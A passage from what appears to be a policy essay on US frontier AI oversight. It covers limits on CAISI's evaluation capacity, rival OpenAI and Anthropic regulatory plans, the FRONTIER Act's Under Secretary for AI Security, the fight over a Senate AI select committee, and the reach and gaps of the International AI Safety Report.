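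The Institute for Security and Technology observes that this requirement is limited by CAISI's capacity to evaluate models. If CAISI could finish 15 evaluations a year and developers submitted 25 models, ten would be released without an evaluation. This is a serious worry because CAISI's budget is very small. The Office of Representative Trahan (2026) puts CAISI's appropriation at $15 million, which is more than ABC News reported.

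The institute's sharper criticism is that Congress could displace the state laws in a day, but the federal tests would take years to develop, and there might be no working rules in the meantime. There is no agreed way to measure loss of control or AI that improves itself, and OpenAI wants CAISI to develop the methods with the companies it would assess. The institute also asks why the government should build up a private assessment industry for roughly five frontier developers, when government staff might do the work faster and more independently.

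Anthropic published a rival plan eight days after OpenAI's. It would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests, as the FAA can with aircraft. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* reports that Representative Ro Khanna called in September for a new agency similar to those for nuclear energy and aviation. An agency with the power to block releases could act on its findings, but it would need to be right about the tests, and it would concentrate the errors from the five-regulator example in one body.

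The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. According to the July summary from the Office of Representative Trahan (2026), this official could make rules, register developers, receive incident reports, and license the private organisations that check safeguards. Developers would have to report loss of control even if nobody was hurt, so the office would receive reports of some incidents that California's law leaves out. The first rules, including minimum requirements for safety frameworks, would be due within 180 days.

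None of the changes Trahan was reported to be making in November would remove this office, though Broadband Breakfast noted at the end of the month that the full text hadn't appeared. With floor preemption, the Under Secretary would see reports from the whole country without being the only one who could write rules. A federal mistake would do less damage, because Illinois could still require something better.

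The office's independence is more doubtful. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary, and the department also promotes American industry. The Atomic Energy Commission had the same conflict, because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Critics thought it put promotion first, so Congress split it up in 1974, and the regulatory half became the NRC.

### The fight over a select committee

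Congress has a similar problem because it divides AI among separate committees for commerce, intelligence, energy, labour and finance. In the autumn of 2026, three Democratic senators, Ruben Gallego, Ben Ray Luján and John Hickenlooper, asked for a select committee on AI.

According to *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026), Luján wrote that AI "does not fit neatly within a single policy lane" and wanted the select committee to hold hearings, recommend policies and coordinate the Senate's work on AI. He didn't specify its members or exact jurisdiction. Hickenlooper (2026) asked both candidates for majority leader to consider the idea in November. He and Luján both promised that it would "complement" the existing committees.

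Leaders of the existing committees weren't reassured. Ted Cruz, the outgoing Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, said that moving AI out of his committee and others "makes no sense", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move*. Ron Wyden, who is due to chair the Finance Committee, wanted to see the specifics. Bernie Sanders, who is expected to chair another committee, said Congress had to make AI a priority whatever approach it took. In the House, some incoming committee leaders lobbied against a select committee to protect their jurisdictions, according to a Semafor report cited by Lau and colleagues.

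Lindblom would have expected this. Each committee defends its own jurisdiction, and nobody is responsible for defending the overall view. But the chairs reasonably argue that their committees already have experienced staff and the power to write laws, and that a new committee could spend its first year learning what they know.

The House faced a similar dispute in 2007, when Speaker Nancy Pelosi wanted a select committee on global warming. John Dingell, who chaired the Energy and Commerce Committee, said such committees were as useful as feathers on a fish. They compromised on a committee that could investigate and hold hearings but not write legislation. The select committee brought the subject more attention, but the major climate bill that the House passed in 2009 came from Energy and Commerce, after Dingell had lost the chair.

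Congress has tried weaker ways of getting an overview. In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, organised nine private forums on AI. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) complain that technology executives got extraordinary access to senators while the public couldn't check what they said. The resulting report emphasised funding and included little about safeguards. Hickok and Rotenberg think secrecy contributed to the failure of later bills, though Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations.

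House Democrats tried to avoid a jurisdictional fight when they created their AI commission in December 2025. The Office of Representative Lofgren (2025) announced that the top Democrats on two standing committees would be co-chairs by virtue of their positions. This arrangement gives committee leaders less reason to object, but it also gives them a say in how much the new body can do.

Schumer won re-election as the Democratic leader on 1 December and hadn't said whether he supported a select committee. His opponent, Chris Van Hollen, had wanted a joint committee of both chambers. The new Congress will formalize the decision on select committees when it adopts its rules in January 2027, according to National Law Review's *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026).

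### What the International AI Safety Report can see

A shared summary of the science already exists in the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, about 100 experts contribute, and some 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD nominated members of its advisory panel. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The experts summarise what researchers know about AI's capabilities, its risks and ways to reduce them, and leave policy recommendations to governments.

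This helps with the first half of the problem. A minister in Kenya or Chile can read the same assessment as one in France, without relying on a developer's sales team or paying for a national institute. The experts also record where they disagree, so officials can tell a scientific dispute from a political one. The 2025 edition describes an "evidence dilemma" that every government faces. A government that acts before the evidence is clear may impose useless rules, but one that waits may act too late.

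The experts work mainly from published evidence, however, and can't require a company to show them an unreleased model, a confidential incident report or the number of agents it is running internally. This kind of report is modelled on those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which summarise measurements that thousands of independent scientists have made. In frontier AI, many of the most important measurements belong to the companies that the report is about.

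It is also slow by the standards of the field. The second edition appeared five months before the Hugging Face attack, so a full account of the attack's significance has to wait for the next one. The experts published two shorter updates in late 2025, which reduces the delay, but even with monthly reports they couldn't have warned anyone about break-ins that the developers hadn't noticed.

Governments could give the experts a confidential annex containing incident reports from the states and the risk reports that developers send to the EU's AI Office. The governments would first have to agree on who could read it. American officials might object to giving Chinese experts details of a flaw in an American model, and developers would worry about their trade secrets. A smaller group of allied governments could agree more easily, but its annex would not cover Chinese developers.
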